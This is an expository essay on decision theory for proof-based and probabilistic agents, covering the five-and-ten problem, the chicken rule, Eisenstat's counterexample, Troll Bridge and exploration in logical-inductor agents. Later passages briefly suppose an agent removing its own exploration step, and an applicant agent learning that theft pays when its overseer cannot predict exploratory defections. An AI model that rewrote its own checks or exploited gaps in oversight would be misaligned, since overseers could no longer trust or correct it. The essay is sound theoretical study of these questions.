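So the agent finds a proof of G, takes the ten and gets 10.

If the agent checks the five first, it takes the ten only if T doesn't prove that the five pays 10. PA can't prove that T doesn't prove this, so line 2 no longer follows. This agent takes the five at levels 0 and 1. At level 2, it takes the ten and gets 0, because PA counts as proving that the agent doesn't take the ten. From level 3 on, it takes the five again. Stronger axioms of the same kind, such as "PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency", only raise the level at which the agent takes the ten and gets 0.

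Fallenstein's optimality theorem doesn't guarantee that a stronger theory will help, because it covers only provably extensional problems. Fallenstein suspected that this problem wasn't provably extensional but hadn't tried to prove it. Two simple programs show that it isn't. One always returns 10, and the other is the program D from the first section, which returns 5 if PA proves 2 + 2 = 5 and otherwise returns 10. At level 1, both programs return 10. But D returned 5 at level 0, so at level 1 PA counts as proving that D doesn't return 10, and D gets 0 while the other program gets 10. PA therefore can't prove that the payoff depends only on the action, although in reality it does.

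Even when a stronger theory T helps, one can construct a similar problem where it does not. If the payoff for the ten depends on what T proves instead of what PA proves, the agent that searches for proofs in T takes the five, whichever action it checks first.

### A wrong answer without a warning

Every version of modal UDT fails on its own evil problem, but Fallenstein considered this failure more troubling because a method for judging whether an agent has chosen well fails here too.

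*Third-person counterfactuals*, the post in which Fallenstein sets out this method, distinguishes the first-person view of an agent asking what would happen if it took an action from the third-person view of an observer asking what would have happened if some other agent had acted differently. The observer can imagine a different program in the agent's place, which Fallenstein calls a physical counterfactual, or imagine that the same program returned something else, which is a logical counterfactual. Fallenstein and colleagues used physical counterfactuals for the optimality theorem because these seemed easier to reason about.

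The choice between physical and logical counterfactuals matters in an evil problem. The agent does badly when judged by physical counterfactuals but not when judged by logical ones, because under logical counterfactuals the copy of the agent that sets the payoffs would change its action too.

Fallenstein proposes a definition of logical counterfactuals that uses the same conditionals as modal UDT: action a leads to payoff u if PA proves "if A = a then U = u" and doesn't prove A ≠ a. For some actions, the definition gives no answer:

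- If PA proves A ≠ a, there are no models in which the agent takes a. Fallenstein calls this not having enough counterfactuals.
- If PA proves neither A ≠ a nor any particular payoff for a, different models give different payoffs. In this case the counterfactuals are ambiguous.

The new definition can help by giving no answer where an earlier method could give a wrong one. For Soares and Fallenstein's program that always returns Low, the earlier method could report that Med was the best action. Under the new definition, the observer gets no answer about Med, because PA proves that the program doesn't return it. In Karl's game, defecting has ambiguous counterfactuals, with a payoff of 5 in some models and 1 in others, and this ambiguity is why his agents fail. The definition does give an answer for cooperating, which is 0.

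If the definition gives an answer for every action, Fallenstein calls the situation fully informative. Modal UDT then always takes an action with the highest of these payoffs. Its search can't stop at a higher payoff, because no action provably leads to one, and it must stop by the time it reaches the best action. Similarly, if PA proves that some action yields the highest payoff on the agent's list, the agent gets that payoff, even if PA proves that it doesn't take some other action.

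An observer might therefore hope to use the definition to tell when modal UDT is reliable. For example, if a problem rewards one action when PA is consistent and the other when it isn't, the counterfactuals are ambiguous, so the observer knows not to expect a good choice.

In the modified five-and-ten problem, this test doesn't detect the agent's mistake. PA proves that taking the five yields 5 and that taking the ten yields 0. It doesn't prove A ≠ 5, because the agent does take the five. It doesn't prove A ≠ 10 either, because it would then also prove "if A = 10 then U = 10", and the agent would take the ten. So the situation is fully informative, and the agent's choice counts as optimal. The theorem is correct, but the observer is checking the agent's choice against the same models that led the agent to misjudge the ten.

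In the comments on the post, Patrick LaVictoire suggested an amendment that allows extra axioms. Under his version, a leads to u if adding some true axiom to PA makes "if A = a then U = u" provable without making A ≠ a provable. Fallenstein liked the idea and sketched a version of modal UDT that would start with PA and move to stronger theories whenever the counterfactuals were ambiguous.

Neither idea corrects the mistake in the modified problem. The PA-based agent that checks the ten first takes the ten only at level 0, where it gets 0. An extra axiom that holds at level 0 does not change that payoff, and one that fails there makes A ≠ 10 provable. The agent in Fallenstein's sketch would never move to a stronger theory, because PA already gives it a single payoff for each action.

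### Which facts should stay fixed

Fallenstein calls the agent's choice suboptimal, though in one place only "arguably" so, because intuitively taking the ten leads to 10. This judgement depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine the agent taking the ten. PA doesn't in fact prove A ≠ 10, and if we hold that fixed and change only the action, the agent gets 10. But PA can't prove that A ≠ 10 has no proof, so the agent can't rely on this fact, and every model where the agent takes the ten contains a proof of A ≠ 10.

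The physical counterfactual also supports Fallenstein's intuition, since any program that takes the ten gets 10. But the agent rejects the ten because of a "proof" that doesn't exist. This case supports Leong's complaint in *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* that the rule avoids a contradiction without defining how to construct a counterfactual. The rule ensures that there are models in which the agent takes the ten, but it doesn't ensure that those models resemble what would happen if it did.

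Always holding fixed what PA proves would not be a good general rule either. It fails in the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor fills the second box only if PA proves that the agent will take just that box. An agent that treated whether this proof exists as fixed would take both boxes, so the predictor would leave the second box empty.

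## The agent that will not cross the bridge

The chicken rule controls what PA can prove about an agent, but it doesn't determine which provable conditionals describe what would have happened. At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant proposed an informal test for this that leaves the agent alone and compares the lengths of proofs:

**If the shortest proof of "if φ then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ then not ψ", then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.**

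Suppose an ordinary program in the five-and-ten universe takes the ten after a long computation. PA proves "if A = 5 then U = 5" in a few lines from the universe's code. A proof of "if A = 5 then U ≠ 5" has to show that A ≠ 5, which usually means following the whole computation. The test therefore assigns a payoff of 5 to taking the five, even though PA proves that the program never takes it.

A proof of A ≠ 5 gives both conditionals in one more step, so a spurious proof obtained this way can't be much shorter than the proof of the other conditional. If the conjecture were true, an agent would not need the chicken rule. It could let PA prove what the agent will do and recognise spurious payoffs by the lengths of their proofs.

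Garrabrant deliberately left three parts of the conjecture vague. "Legitimate counterfactual consequence" refers to an intuition, such as the intuition that an agent who took both boxes in Newcomb's problem would find the second one empty. "Much shorter" could mean something like half as long. He also didn't specify a proof system, although Slepnev had once said he could defeat any length criterion by tweaking the system. At first, the conjecture seemed wrong to most people at the workshop. They called it the "Trolljecture" after many failed attempts to refute it.

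### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat refuted the conjecture in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* with this universe and agent:

```
U():
    if A() = 2: return 5
    if A() = 1 and PA is consistent: return 10
    if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent: return 0

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10": return 1
    else: return 2
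```

Action 2 is guaranteed to yield 5. Action 1 yields 10 because PA is consistent, but PA can't prove its own consistency. The agent only needs to check whether it can prove that action 1 yields 10, because nothing else could make action 1 the better choice.

Let P be the sentence "if A = 1 then U = 0". PA proves each of these lines:

1. If A = 1, then PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 10", by the agent's code.
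2. If □P and A = 1, then □(A ≠ 1), because PA proves two different payoffs for action 1.
3. If A = 1, then □(A = 1), because PA can verify the proof in line 1 and follow the agent's code.
4. If □P and A = 1, then PA is inconsistent, from lines 2 and 3.
5. If □P and A = 1, then U = 0, by the universe's code.
6. □P → P, which restates line 5.
7. P, from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

If the agent took action 1, it would get 10, and P would be false. PA is sound, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. A program that always returns 1 gets 10.

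PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 0", but it can't prove "if A = 1 then U ≠ 0" because the agent takes action 1 and gets 0 in the nonstandard model M from the first section, where PA "proves" everything. According to the conjecture, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of at most n symbols, which answers the possible objection that a comparison with a nonexistent proof is a degenerate case. PA then proves both conditionals. The proof that action 1 yields 0 takes only about log n symbols. PA also proves that action 1 yields 10, through a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes action 2. Every such proof has more than n symbols, because otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA would be inconsistent.

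### The exchange about a chicken step

Eisenstat had first described the example in a comment on the conjecture. In that version, the agent was modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule, and it checked the safe action before the risky one. Fallenstein asked how PA could show, without assuming its own soundness, that it never proves that the agent avoids the safe action. Eisenstat replied that if there were such a proof, PA could verify it and then use the chicken rule to prove that the agent takes the safe action, so PA would be inconsistent.

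This reply is correct for the first action the agent checks but not for the second, and the order of the checks undermines this version of the example. If PA is inconsistent, the agent's first check succeeds and it takes the safe action. So if the agent takes the risky action, PA is consistent and the payoff is 10. PA can prove this, so the agent finds the proof, takes the risky action and gets 10.

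The example works if the chicken step checks the risky action first. The agent then takes that action only if PA is inconsistent, so PA proves that its payoff is 0. The chicken rule even helps to refute the conjecture, because it prevents PA from proving that the agent avoids the risky action, and so from proving a different payoff for it. Fallenstein also pointed out that the modified five-and-ten problem from the previous section is a counterexample for the same reason.

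### Reasoning from the action back to its cause

Eisenstat argues that we should trust our intuition that action 1 would have yielded 10. Even someone unsure might divide their probability between 10 and 0, and it would be surprising if the right account of counterfactuals assigned certainty to 0, the less plausible answer.

His stronger argument is about line 1 of the proof, which goes from A = 1 to the conclusion that the agent's proof search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this inference runs from an effect back to its cause. The inference is logically valid, but people don't usually reason this way about what an action would cause. If someone pushes a barometer's needle to "storm", we don't expect a storm, even though the needle normally indicates the weather.

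Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects as a graph, have a standard way to avoid this mistake. We cut the links between the action and its causes, so that changing the action affects only what lies downstream of it. In Eisenstat's universe, this would mean setting A to 1 while leaving the facts about PA alone, and the payoff would be 10. But nobody had a good equivalent for logical facts, which have no agreed graph to cut.

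One possible defence of the payoff of 0 is that the right counterfactual depends on what the reasoner knows, and a reasoner confined to PA doesn't know that PA is consistent, though we do. Eisenstat considered this in the original discussion and wasn't satisfied. If PA gave no answer about action 1, ignorance would explain it, but PA gives a definite answer, as if the agent's choice could make arithmetic inconsistent. Another participant suggested that the agent might consistently see its choice that way, though they mostly didn't believe the defence.

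*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by adding the facts we want to hold fixed as axioms. It assigns each sentence a value between 0 and 1 according to how short its proof is compared with the proof of its negation. For example, if a sentence has a proof of 100 symbols and its negation has one of 900, the sentence gets 900/1,000 = 0.9. In Eisenstat's example, we add the axioms that PA is consistent and that A = 1. Together they lead to a contradiction, so every sentence is provable. But U = 10 has a short proof directly from the universe's code, while a proof of U = 0 is much longer because it has to use Gödel's second incompleteness theorem or something similar. The value of U = 10 is therefore close to 1. Eisenstat then found a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built counterfactuals based on proof length into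 a variant of logical induction, which required generalising ordinary probability.

### The troll under the bridge

Eisenstat's example became better known as a story. In *Troll Bridge* (2019), Demski credits the results to Eisenstat and, less confidently, the story to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being on the bridge when it explodes.

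In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely pays 10, an explosion pays −10, and staying off the bridge pays 0. These are Eisenstat's payoffs doubled and then reduced by 10, so for an agent that only compares payoffs it is the same problem. The agent is a form of modal UDT:

```
A():
    if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 10": cross
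    else if PA proves "if A() = stay then U() = 10": stay
    else if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 0": cross
    else if PA proves "if A() = stay then U() = 0": stay
    else: stay
```

Let P be "if A = cross then U = −10". Suppose that PA proves P and that the agent crosses. To cross, the agent must have found a proof that crossing gives U = 10 or U = 0. PA then proves two different values of U for crossing, and therefore proves that the agent doesn't cross. From this, PA also gets a proof that crossing gives U = 10, which is the first thing the agent looks for. PA can verify that proof, so it proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge, so U = −10. This reasoning can take place in PA, so PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent therefore doesn't cross, and it has a proof that the bridge would have blown up if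 it had.

Demski's write-up applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter, Stuart, pointed out that the theorem doesn't generally hold under an assumption. The argument above avoids this problem because P already contains "if A = cross" and no assumption remains when the theorem is applied.

Stuart had earlier objected that the argument depends on the agent's last line. If the agent crossed by default, its crossing wouldn't show that PA had proved anything good about crossing. Changing only that line makes no difference to this agent. PA proves that staying yields 0, so the agent never reaches the last line, and PA can prove that it doesn't.

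The order of the questions does make a difference. The table uses the method of levels from the section on modal UDT.

| Agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about crossing first | crosses, −10 | stays, 0 | stays, 0 |
| Asks about staying first | stays, 0 | crosses, 10 | crosses, 10 |

An agent that first asks about staying would stay if PA were inconsistent. Crossing therefore implies that PA is consistent, so PA proves that crossing pays 10, and the agent crosses safely. Demski's general reply to Stuart also covers this case. The troll is supposed to punish whatever counts as a bad reason for a given agent, so one can change the troll to match the agent. For this agent, the troll could blow up the bridge if PA proves that the agent doesn't cross. The agent then crosses at level 1 and gets −10, and from level 2 on it stays. This new bridge has the same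 structure as Fallenstein's modified five-and-ten problem.

Changing the troll's trigger weakens one of Demski's complaints. He objected that the agent reasons as if it controlled whether PA is consistent, but he concedes that this objection doesn't apply when the trigger is different. He still complains that the agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of its own insanity, and that it reaches this view by a circular argument.

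### A version with probabilities

An agent that acts only on proofs has an excuse for staying off the bridge, because it can't prove that PA is consistent and has no way to weigh a small risk. Demski therefore gives the problem to an agent that uses probabilities. The agent assigns probability 0 to anything its logic refutes and probability 1 to anything its logic proves. It follows these rules in order:

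1. If crossing has probability 0, cross.
2. If staying has probability 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and stay if there is a tie.

Rules 1 and 2 are a version of the chicken rule, and they also keep the expected payoffs well defined. The troll blows up the bridge if rule 1 causes the agent to cross.

Suppose that the agent's logic proves P and that the agent crosses. Rule 3 can't be the reason it crossed, since the agent would be certain that crossing yields −10 and staying yields 0. So it crossed because of rule 1, and the troll blew up the bridge. This proves □P → P, and Löb's theorem gives P. The agent is therefore certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays.

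The proof makes the agent certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, whatever probability it started with. If it had instead kept a 1% chance that it would cross because of rule 1, the expected payoff of crossing would have been 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, far more than the 0 for staying. Demski notes that the agent would still stay if the explosion had a payoff of −0.000001, although a safe crossing gives 10. Breaking ties in favour of crossing doesn't help, because the troll can treat a tie as a bad reason too.

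This agent is logically omniscient. Demski thinks the argument needs only an agent that respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A commenter doubted that. If "provable" means provable in PA, an agent with limited reasoning may cross because it hasn't found the proof. If it means "within reach of the agent's search", only finitely many sentences are provable, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski replied that a bounded version of Löb's theorem should solve this problem, and referred to Critch's paper. That seems plausible, but Critch's theorem has its own conditions, and Demski acknowledged that a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof.

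### Why the chicken rule and exploration count as bad reasons

A good reason to cross the bridge is that crossing would lead to a good outcome. An agent that crosses because of the chicken rule does so because it had concluded that it wouldn't, regardless of the outcome. An agent that explores by occasionally taking each action at random also crosses without regard to the outcome.

Demski connects the chicken rule to random exploration through a series of rules. The rule for actions of probability 0 adapts the original chicken rule to an agent that uses probabilities, and one can extend it to actions whose probability is below some small number ε. Random exploration uses an outside source of chance in place of the agent's own confidence. All these rules let the agent evaluate actions it would otherwise never take, because the chicken rule gives it models in which it takes them and exploration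 gives it experience of taking them.

If the agent crosses only when one of these rules makes it cross, the troll blows up the bridge on every crossing the agent can reason about or learn from. Demski's exploring agent plays repeatedly, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses by exploring or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing on a given round yields −10, and it crosses anyway. Then either it is exploring or PA is inconsistent, and in both cases crossing does yield −10. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

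Demski claims that an exploring agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and never choose to cross again. He leaves out the derivation. *Passing Troll Bridge* considers such a proof for a version with payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying, and calls the proof "rather sketchy". Discussion of that version suggested that the agent might be able to cross.

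An agent that learns only from rewards, without logic, can also fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration. Demski doesn't count this as the same problem, because such an agent crosses if it starts out optimistic about the bridge, whereas the agent with the Löbian proof refuses regardless of its initial beliefs.

### Is it reasonable to refuse?

One commenter gave a version of the agent's reasoning that makes it sound sensible. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That amounts to proving that its logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. The bridge would therefore explode, so the agent had better not cross. On this reading, the agent describes itself correctly, since an outside observer who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion.

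Demski agreed with the description but thought the reasoning was neither obviously pathological nor obviously sane. He compared it to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only a poor player would put the queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so the sacrifice is a mistake. But the player should work out what follows from the move before deciding whether it is foolish. Otherwise, a move can look insane just because the player avoids it.

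The commenter replied that a weak player who can't prove the checkmate may be right to distrust queen sacrifices, and that someone whose skill varies from day to day should take recent blunders into account. Demski conceded this, but he still rejected circular reasoning in which the move looks bad because the player expects bad moves to follow, and the player expects bad moves to follow only because this one looks bad. He could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent doesn't reason this way, since it has an independent reason for caution in being unable to prove that crossing is safe. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk, and only the Löbian proof makes it certain of disaster.

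Another commenter argued that the agent's conditionals are right for somebody else watching it cross, but that the agent, when deciding, should consider only what its crossing would cause. This agrees with Eisenstat's point about causes and effects. Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard problem in which a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory, in its simplest form, recommends not smoking because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. Similarly, the agent stays off the bridge because crossing would be evidence of a fault in its logic.

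The charge of using a faulty counterfactual therefore applies most strongly to the probabilistic agent. The proof-based agent's choice is defensible, but its certainty about the explosion is harder to defend, because PA is consistent and any program that simply crosses gets 10.

Demski describes the result as a catch-22. An agent without the chicken rule can be misled by spurious proofs that it won't take an action, but adding the rule means it can be misled by a Löbian proof about what happens if the rule applies. He doesn't recommend dropping the rule, because the spurious proofs it blocks are much more common than trolls. One could also accept that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will sometimes make this mistake.

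### Where the argument could fail

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski reports that Eisenstat had used Troll Bridge to argue for a broad form of causal decision theory, in which the agent's estimates of what its actions would lead to don't have to follow from its proofs. The Löbian argument works only if an agent that has proved that crossing is bad would cross only for a bad reason. If the agent's estimate for crossing stays at 10 despite the proof, it crosses for a reason the troll accepts and gets 10. A proof of P then no longer makes P true, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove P.

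Because the argument fails, the agent never finds a proof that crossing is bad. Its expected payoff given that it crosses can be 10, which agrees with its separate estimate. This agreement matters to Demski because he argues elsewhere in the post that an agent whose two estimates differ will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. He proposes that the estimates should agree in situations that really arise but may differ in hypothetical ones, such as the supposition that PA proves P.

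A commenter on the original post worried that this kind of agent would have to disregard a valid proof about its own payoff if it found one. Demski accepted this and thought any solution would need something similar, because an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will refuse to cross. The troll could treat any gap between the two estimates as a bad reason to cross. Demski answered that the troll would then be punishing everyone who decides differently from evidential decision theory, so refusing would no longer look like a mistake. He had not yet constructed an agent that meets his requirements.

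## Exploration in agents that use probabilities

An agent that uses probabilities can rate an action a by its conditional expected payoff, the average payoff in the cases where it takes a, without having to prove what a leads to. To compute this payoff, it multiplies the probability of each such case by the payoff in that case, adds up the results, and divides by the probability that A = a.

This gives 0/0 for an action the agent is certain it won't take, as in the first section. Benson-Tilsen describes this as the probabilistic form of spurious counterfactuals. An agent that knows too much about its own beliefs may deduce its expected payoffs, and from them which actions it won't take.

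If an action has a tiny positive probability, its conditional payoff is well defined but unreliable. Suppose the agent takes the ten with probability 0.001. This contributes 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 dollars to its overall expected payoff. If the agent underestimates this contribution by 0.006 dollars, it computes a conditional payoff of 0.004/0.001 = 4 dollars for the ten and prefers the five. *Musings on Exploration* cites a general theorem that dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in the estimate. The agent would correct an overestimate, because it would take the ten and see what it paid, but an underestimate can last.

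### A chicken rule for actions of probability zero

Benson-Tilsen warned that a rule to take any action of probability zero may guarantee each action only an infinitesimal probability in the framework that Christiano and others proposed in 2013. An infinitesimal probability is above zero but below every ordinary positive fraction.

In that framework, an agent can know its own probabilities to any degree of precision, but not always exactly. If it gives a sentence a probability strictly between 0.2 and 0.4, it is certain that the probability lies in that range. Suppose the agent is certain that it takes the five only when the rule applies, which is when "A = 5" has probability zero. Then:

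1. "A = 5" can't have an ordinary positive probability such as 0.01. The agent would be certain that the probability was above 0.005, so it would be certain that the rule didn't apply and that it wouldn't take the five. The probability would then be 0.
2. The probability is therefore 0, and the agent is certain that it is below 0.01, below 0.0001, and below every other positive fraction.
3. The agent can't give any positive probability to its being exactly 0, because it would then give the same positive probability to taking the five.

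The agent is therefore certain that the probability is infinitesimal. As an ordinary number the probability is still 0, so the conditional payoff is still 0/0. An agent that could read the exact value would also carry out the rule and take the five after being certain that it wouldn't.

Game theorists calculate with infinitesimal probabilities, and they treat an unexpected move as a tremble of the player's hand. The ratio of two infinitesimals can be an ordinary number, so taking the ten would have a conditional payoff. But that payoff would depend on what the agent believes about trembles, so the agent could still misjudge the action, as in the cosmic-ray example.

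### Logical inductors

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, studied the five-and-ten problem for agents that get their probabilities from a logical inductor. On day n, the inductor assigns probabilities Pₙ to mathematical sentences.

A logical inductor works like a betting market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. Programs called traders buy and sell shares, and a separate process settles the bets by proving more and more theorems. An algorithm that sets the prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

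The output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact, so an inductor can assign a probability to it before the program has finished. An agent can therefore consult predictions of its own action, and it can behave pseudorandomly by doing the opposite of what it predicts. In a short talk, Garrabrant gave the example of an agent that goes left if the inductor gives "left" a probability below 1/2, and otherwise goes right. If the probability kept rising well above 1/2, the agent would go right each time, and a trader could profit without limit by betting on "right". A similar argument rules out probabilities that keep falling well below 1/2. The probability therefore approaches 1/2, and the inductor can predict the agent's moves no better than coin flips. If the threshold is 0.01 instead, the agent goes left about 1% of the time.

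### How the agent can settle on five

Garrabrant's first agent plays the five-and-ten problem once a day. Eₙ is the expected payoff according to the inductor on day n:

```
A_n():
    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10): return 5
    else: return 10
```

Garrabrant scales the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, but the agent makes the same choices if the payoffs are in dollars. Garrabrant shows that, with some logical inductors, the agent ends up always taking the five, though one would hope that it ends up always taking the ten.

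Such an inductor has one trader that starts with most of the money. This trader uses conditional contracts, which are bets that the market cancels if a stated condition is false. It spends its money to hold the expected payoff at 5 given the five, and near 0 given the ten. No other trader can afford to move these prices much, so the agent takes the five. The contracts about the five turn out to be accurate. The market cancels the contracts about the ten, because the agent didn't take it. The trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day. (This assumes that each day's bets settle before the next day. If they take longer, the trader can do it on days that are far enough apart.)

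The example shows that the definition of a logical inductor allows the failure, not that a typical inductor would cause it. Sam Eisenstat defended this kind of worst-case analysis in the comments, arguing that it is hard to analyse precisely how inductors behave. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in very capable agents, but said it was a difficult question whether they would.

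Another commenter proposed changing the market instead of the agent. Before each decision, new traders would bet enough money on every action to keep its probability above some ε, which might make the rich trader lose its money. Eisenstat answered that the trader loses nothing on a cancelled contract, however high the action's market probability was. The trader can lose money only if the agent takes the ten on some days.

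### Epsilon-exploration

Garrabrant's second agent does take each action sometimes. It has a small threshold ε, such as 0.01:

```
A_n():
    if P_n(A_n = 5) < ε: return 5
    if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε: return 10
    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10): return 5
    else: return 10
```

The first two lines make the agent explore by taking any action it is too sure it won't take. Suppose the rich trader again holds the expected payoff of the ten near 0. The agent now takes the ten on about 1% of days. On those days the contracts about the ten take effect, and the trader has to pay $10 for each contract it sold for almost nothing. This happens infinitely often, so the trader eventually runs out of money. Other traders can then raise the estimate to 10, and the agent takes the ten except when it explores.

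Garrabrant showed that the lower density of taking the five is at most ε. The lower density is the lowest value that the share of the first N days on which the agent takes the five keeps coming close to as N grows. With ε = 0.01, this share keeps returning to about 1% or less. It may rise above 1% in between, because the agent's explorations can come in long runs. If the share stays at 1%, the agent earns an average of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95 dollars a day.

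Garrabrant calls the chicken rule the analogous fix for proof-based agents. But an agent with the chicken rule never carries out the rule if its theory is sound, while an exploring agent does take the five on some days and loses $5 each time. In the discussion after the talk, someone described exploration as something the agent would only pretend to do. Garrabrant agreed that the exploration rule was awful, but said the agent "will in fact do" the exploratory actions "with probability ε".

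The chicken rule and exploration differ because they have to prevent different things. The chicken rule keeps proofs of A ≠ 10 out of a sound theory just by being in the agent's code. A wrong bet about the ten's payoff can stand forever if the agent never takes the ten, because only an actual payoff can show that the bet was wrong.

People predict the results of many actions without trying them. One commenter on the talk attributed this to our assumption that the world follows simple rules. Logic alone doesn't rule out a reward for diving into a sewer, and a person who never dives in would never find out. An agent that doesn't assume simple rules has to accept some failures to learn what its actions do.

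Another commenter on *Musings on Exploration* thought an agent could learn mostly from other agents' failures. A very large agent could simulate a somewhat smaller one facing the same choice and learn from that agent's explorations, even if the larger agent faced the choice only once. The post's author replied that the standard design still makes every agent explore at the same rate, however much it learns from others.

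### Exploring less and less

An agent could lose less from exploration by exploring less often over time. *Density Zero Exploration*, which credits its idea to Garrabrant, shows how far the rate can fall.

If the agent explores with probability 1/2ⁿ on day n, the expected number of explorations over all time is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and a rich trader can survive the losses from them. With probability 1/n, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but a trader can trade only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the probabilities again add up to 1. If those days matter most, the agent can make the wrong choice on all of them.

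The remedy is to explore infinitely often on every set of days that a trader could efficiently pick out. The agent gives each such set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding to 1. It explores with a probability equal to the sum of p(X)/k over all the sets X that contain the current day, where the day is the kth member of X. This probability falls towards 0 over time, but its sum over the days in any one set is still infinite.

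The guarantee may take a very long time to matter. If the set of powers of 2 has a weight of 0.01, its terms add up to one expected exploration only after about 10⁴³ days in that set.

A follow-up post, *a difficulty with density zero exploration*, found a gap in the obvious proof that the agent explores infinitely often. In that proof, a trader profits by betting against explorations that never happen. If the results arrive too slowly, the trader may have to run up unlimited debts while it waits. The author later decided this wasn't a serious problem, because results only need to arrive promptly on some of the days in each set.

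### Actions that can't be undone

Falling rates don't answer Garrabrant's first objection, that a single exploratory action could be disastrous. Suppose an agent has a disastrous option in each of 10,000 decisions and explores it with probability 0.001 each time. If the explorations are independent, the chance that it never takes a disastrous option is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A rate that falls to zero is no better in the long run if the agent still explores infinitely often. The post on density zero exploration acknowledges that an agent must never take an action that destroys all value forever, and that this conflicts with the need to keep exploring.

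*Musings on Exploration* gives launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits as examples of dangerous exploration. It predicts that any agent with an exploration step would eventually remove it. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent that recognised the step as useful would have a reason to keep it.

The author would prefer an agent to explore only when the information is worth the risk. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, works this way. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Garrabrant's set-up can't represent this trade-off, because each day's payoff is separate and no action can ruin later days.

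AIXI can get stuck in much the same way as Garrabrant's first agent. Jan Leike and Hutter showed that, with some starting beliefs, AIXI gives a high probability to a world where any departure from a certain sequence of actions leads to hell. It then follows that sequence forever and never finds out whether that belief is true.

### When exploration teaches the wrong lesson

Garrabrant considers the other objection more serious. The agent can now take an action for two reasons, because it expects the highest payoff or because it is exploring, and the consequences may differ. To show this, Garrabrant adds a reward for being predicted to take the five. In dollars, the payoff is

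U = A + 100p,

where p is the probability that the agent's own inductor gives to "A = 5". This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent. With ε = 0.01, the payoffs are:

| What the agent usually takes | p | Payoff if it takes the five | Payoff if it takes the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| The ten | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

An agent that usually takes the five gets 104 dollars on most days. When it explores, it takes the ten and gets 109, because the inductor didn't predict the exploration and p is still 0.99. The agent learns that the ten pays 5 dollars more, and switches. Once it usually takes the ten, it gets 11 dollars on most days and 6 when it explores by taking the five, so it never switches back.

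On any given day, the ten pays 5 dollars more than the five, and exploration measures this difference correctly. It can't measure the 98 dollars that depend on which action the agent usually takes, because one unpredicted action doesn't change p. A causal decision theorist would accept the agent's choice, since p is already settled when the agent acts. But a program that always takes the five earns close to 105 dollars a day once the inductor has learnt to predict it.

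The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts out cooperating, the opponent can't foresee its exploratory defections, so they earn high rewards and the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to predict defection, but the agent never connects this with its own choices. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee an exploratory theft, or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing, so stealing looks profitable, even though an applicant that stole as a regular policy would not get the job.

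The problem disappears if the predictor can foresee exploration. If p is 1 when the agent is about to take the five and 0 when it is about to take the ten, the payoffs are 105 and 10, and the agent learns from exploration to take the five. Garrabrant notes that a predictor much more powerful than the agent would have this effect.

*Predictable Exploration* considers making the explorations predictable instead. This helps in problems like Newcomb's, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma an agent that predictably cooperates gives the other player a reason to defect, so the agent would probably learn to defect too. The post therefore suggests exploring over policies, such as cooperating slightly more often than the agent expects the other player to. Predictable exploration also conflicts with a requirement that Demski and Garrabrant state, because an agent that can tell it isn't about to explore can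 treat ordinary days as a separate case and ignore what it learnt from exploring. In Garrabrant's example the predictor and the agent share the same beliefs, so an exploration can't be predictable to only one of them.

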